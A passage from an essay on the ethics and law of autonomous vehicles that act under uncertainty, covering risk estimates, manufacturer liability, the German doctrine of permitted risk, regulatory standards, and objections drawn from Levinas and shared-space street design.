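Choosing at random may still be appropriate when two people have equal claims to be spared, just as a lottery can be a fair way to allocate a scarce drug. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, studied people's attitudes to letting machines choose this way. The case for random choice rests on fairness and would be just as strong if the machine knew exactly what would happen.

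### When the maker knew

Suppose the car in the running example keeps its speed and hits a child. If its software had output only "bag", the maker could call this an accident that nobody foresaw. If the software had recorded "child, 1%", compared the options and driven on, the maker's records would show that it accepted a chance of killing a child to save its passenger a few seconds. Under both law and ordinary morality, people are usually judged more severely for risks they took knowingly than for risks they were unaware of, so an explicit estimate seems to add a wrong.

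This objection is strongest when two cars behave identically and only one has the estimate. But an estimate is meant to change what the car does. A maker whose car estimates a 1% chance of a child and slows down has knowingly imposed a risk, but has also reduced that risk by more than half. It would be strange to blame this maker more than one whose car drove on at full speed because it had no estimate.

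The maker whose car stores no probabilities isn't innocent either. It has presumably tested its classifier, so it knows that some of the objects labelled "bag" are children. If it avoided measuring the error rate so that it could deny knowing it, that is wilful blindness, which English and American criminal law treats much like knowledge.

A defender of the objection could answer that knowing about a particular victim is worse than knowing a statistic. Lawyers who have considered whether carmakers could be guilty of murder make a similar distinction. Statistics may show that some car will eventually face a fatal dilemma, but nobody can foresee when, where or how, which makes intent hard to establish. A recorded "child, 1%" weakens the carmakers' defence a little, because it concerns one object at one moment. Yet no person reads the number in time to act on it. The people who could be blamed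 wrote the car's decision rule long before, when they had only statistics, and it is the rule that they should have to justify.

The estimate is useful for that purpose because, if it is recorded, the child's parents can ask whether the 1% was calibrated and how heavily the planner penalised delay, which shows how much of a passenger's time it treated as equal to a child's life. Without the record, investigators would have to infer the weighting from the car's behaviour. In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl stress transparency for cases where manufacturers and the public disagree about the principles. The benefit disappears if a company deletes the records or can refuse to disclose them, so it depends on regulation as much as on software.

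Being open about a risk doesn't make it acceptable to the people exposed to it. Krügel and Uhl discuss a contractualist view on which imposing a risk is justified only if those affected have agreed that it is acceptable. They suggest that an algorithm trained on the judgements of a representative sample could count as carrying out a collective agreement, and that these judgements have some authority because people make them before knowing which situation they will be in. This stretches the idea of agreement. Many participants may have rejected the average lane position, and the sample covered ages 18 to 69, so the child in the road would have had no say. Even a better procedure would need estimates, because people can't agree to a risk without knowing how large it is.

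### The risk that the law permits

German criminal law has a doctrine of permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*) for activities that are dangerous but useful. Broadly, someone who causes harm while taking proper care in such an activity has not acted negligently, even though everybody knows the activity will sometimes kill. Ordinary driving is a standard example. Under this doctrine, knowingly imposing a risk is wrong only if the risk exceeds the level that society accepts.

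Keiichi Ito argues that this arrangement has always been lopsided, because society tolerates the risk of motor traffic for its own benefit, but individual drivers bear almost all of the burden when the risk materialises (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving*, 2026). He thinks the arrangement has lasted because fault-based liability is convenient and people tend to look for an individual to blame, but that it becomes untenable once software has replaced the driver's judgement.

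Ito proposes treating accidents involving automated driving as legally justified, on a ground not yet in any statute. Liability would move to the public authorities that approve and supervise the technology, and manufacturers would pay into a scheme modelled on compensation for nuclear damage.

If this worked, it would remove much of the incentive to avoid estimating risks. A record of "child, 1%" would be evidence of whether the car had stayed within the risk that the authority approved, rather than an admission that a prosecutor could use against an engineer. The victim's family could also get compensation without having to show which programmer made a mistake.

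Under the proposal, carmakers would have less reason to make their cars safer, because somebody else would be liable for the crashes. Requiring higher contributions from manufacturers with worse accident records would restore some of that incentive, while a flat fee would not. The justification would also depend on accurate estimates. If a car's classifier underestimated the chance that a child was present, the authority that approved the car would have permitted a larger risk than it thought. And calling the death justified implies that nobody wronged the child, which her parents could reasonably dispute even if they received compensation.

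The doctrine also needs a limit, but current rules for automated vehicles don't set a numerical one. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) compares the regulations of the United Nations, the EU, Germany and the UK. The UN and EU rules require the absence of unreasonable risk, mainly to life and limb, but don't specify how much risk is reasonable. The German regulation is ambiguous because some of its wording assumes a complete absence of risk.

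If the law allowed no risk at all, a car that recorded a 1% chance that an object was a child and drove on, even slowly, would have created evidence of its own violation, while a car that recorded only "bag" would look compliant. That rule would favor the less informative system. A standard of reasonable risk gives makers a use for the estimate, because they can't show that a risk was reasonable without saying how large it was.

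### Levinas and streets without signs

A more radical objection is that calculating with uncertainty is a way of avoiding responsibility. It draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics begins when we meet another person's face, which places an unlimited demand on us before we reason about anything. We can never fully know or predict another person. On this view, basing driverless cars on trolley problems is a mistaken attempt to escape that uncertainty. If we decide in advance who should be hit, we lose sight of our responsibility to the person who is actually there. A machine has no face in Levinas's sense, but it can make us aware of the people it will encounter.

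This criticism of trolley problems has some force, and it applies even more clearly to a machine that acts on its best guess. If a car is 99% sure that an object is a bag and treats it as certainly a bag, it has ruled out the possibility of a child, which a car that keeps the 1% at least takes into account. Probabilities are open to a different criticism. Putting a number on a doubt makes it seem dealt with, so nobody has to think about the child again once the planner has calculated 0.01 × 100 and the total is acceptable.

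But an unlimited responsibility to each person gives no guidance when a car can protect the cyclist only by endangering its passengers. Levinas accepted that when a third person appears, we have to compare people's claims, and he called this justice. To compare claims under uncertainty, we need some idea of how likely each person is to be hurt. Perhaps the objection is most useful as a warning to designers to keep revisiting the figures they have accepted.

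Its supporters cite the work of the Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman, who removed signs, signals and kerbs so that drivers, cyclists and pedestrians shared the same space. The idea is that drivers who don't know who has priority will slow down and look at each other. Uncertainty then makes the street safer, which seems to support keeping it instead of removing it by calculation.

But the uncertainty helps only because drivers notice it and respond. On such a street, a driver who was confidently wrong about what a pedestrian would do would be dangerous, as would a car that acted on its best guess. A planner that accounts for uncertainty about whether a pedestrian will cross, and slows the car to get more information, behaves much more like the drivers Monderman wanted. His streets therefore fit premise 1 quite well. But they depend on low speeds, which leave time to look and make mistakes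 less harmful, so they provide little guidance for a motorway.

Levinas's point still applies to how people on these streets settle who goes first. They do it partly by exchanging glances and gestures, while a planner forecasts what the pedestrian will do. Suppose the planner correctly predicts that a pedestrian will wait 97% of the time, so the car always goes first. She may be waiting only because she has learned that these cars don't stop. The forecast would then be perfectly calibrated partly because of the car's own behaviour. A calibration test would not reveal this problem, because it doesn't measure whether she ever gets to cross.
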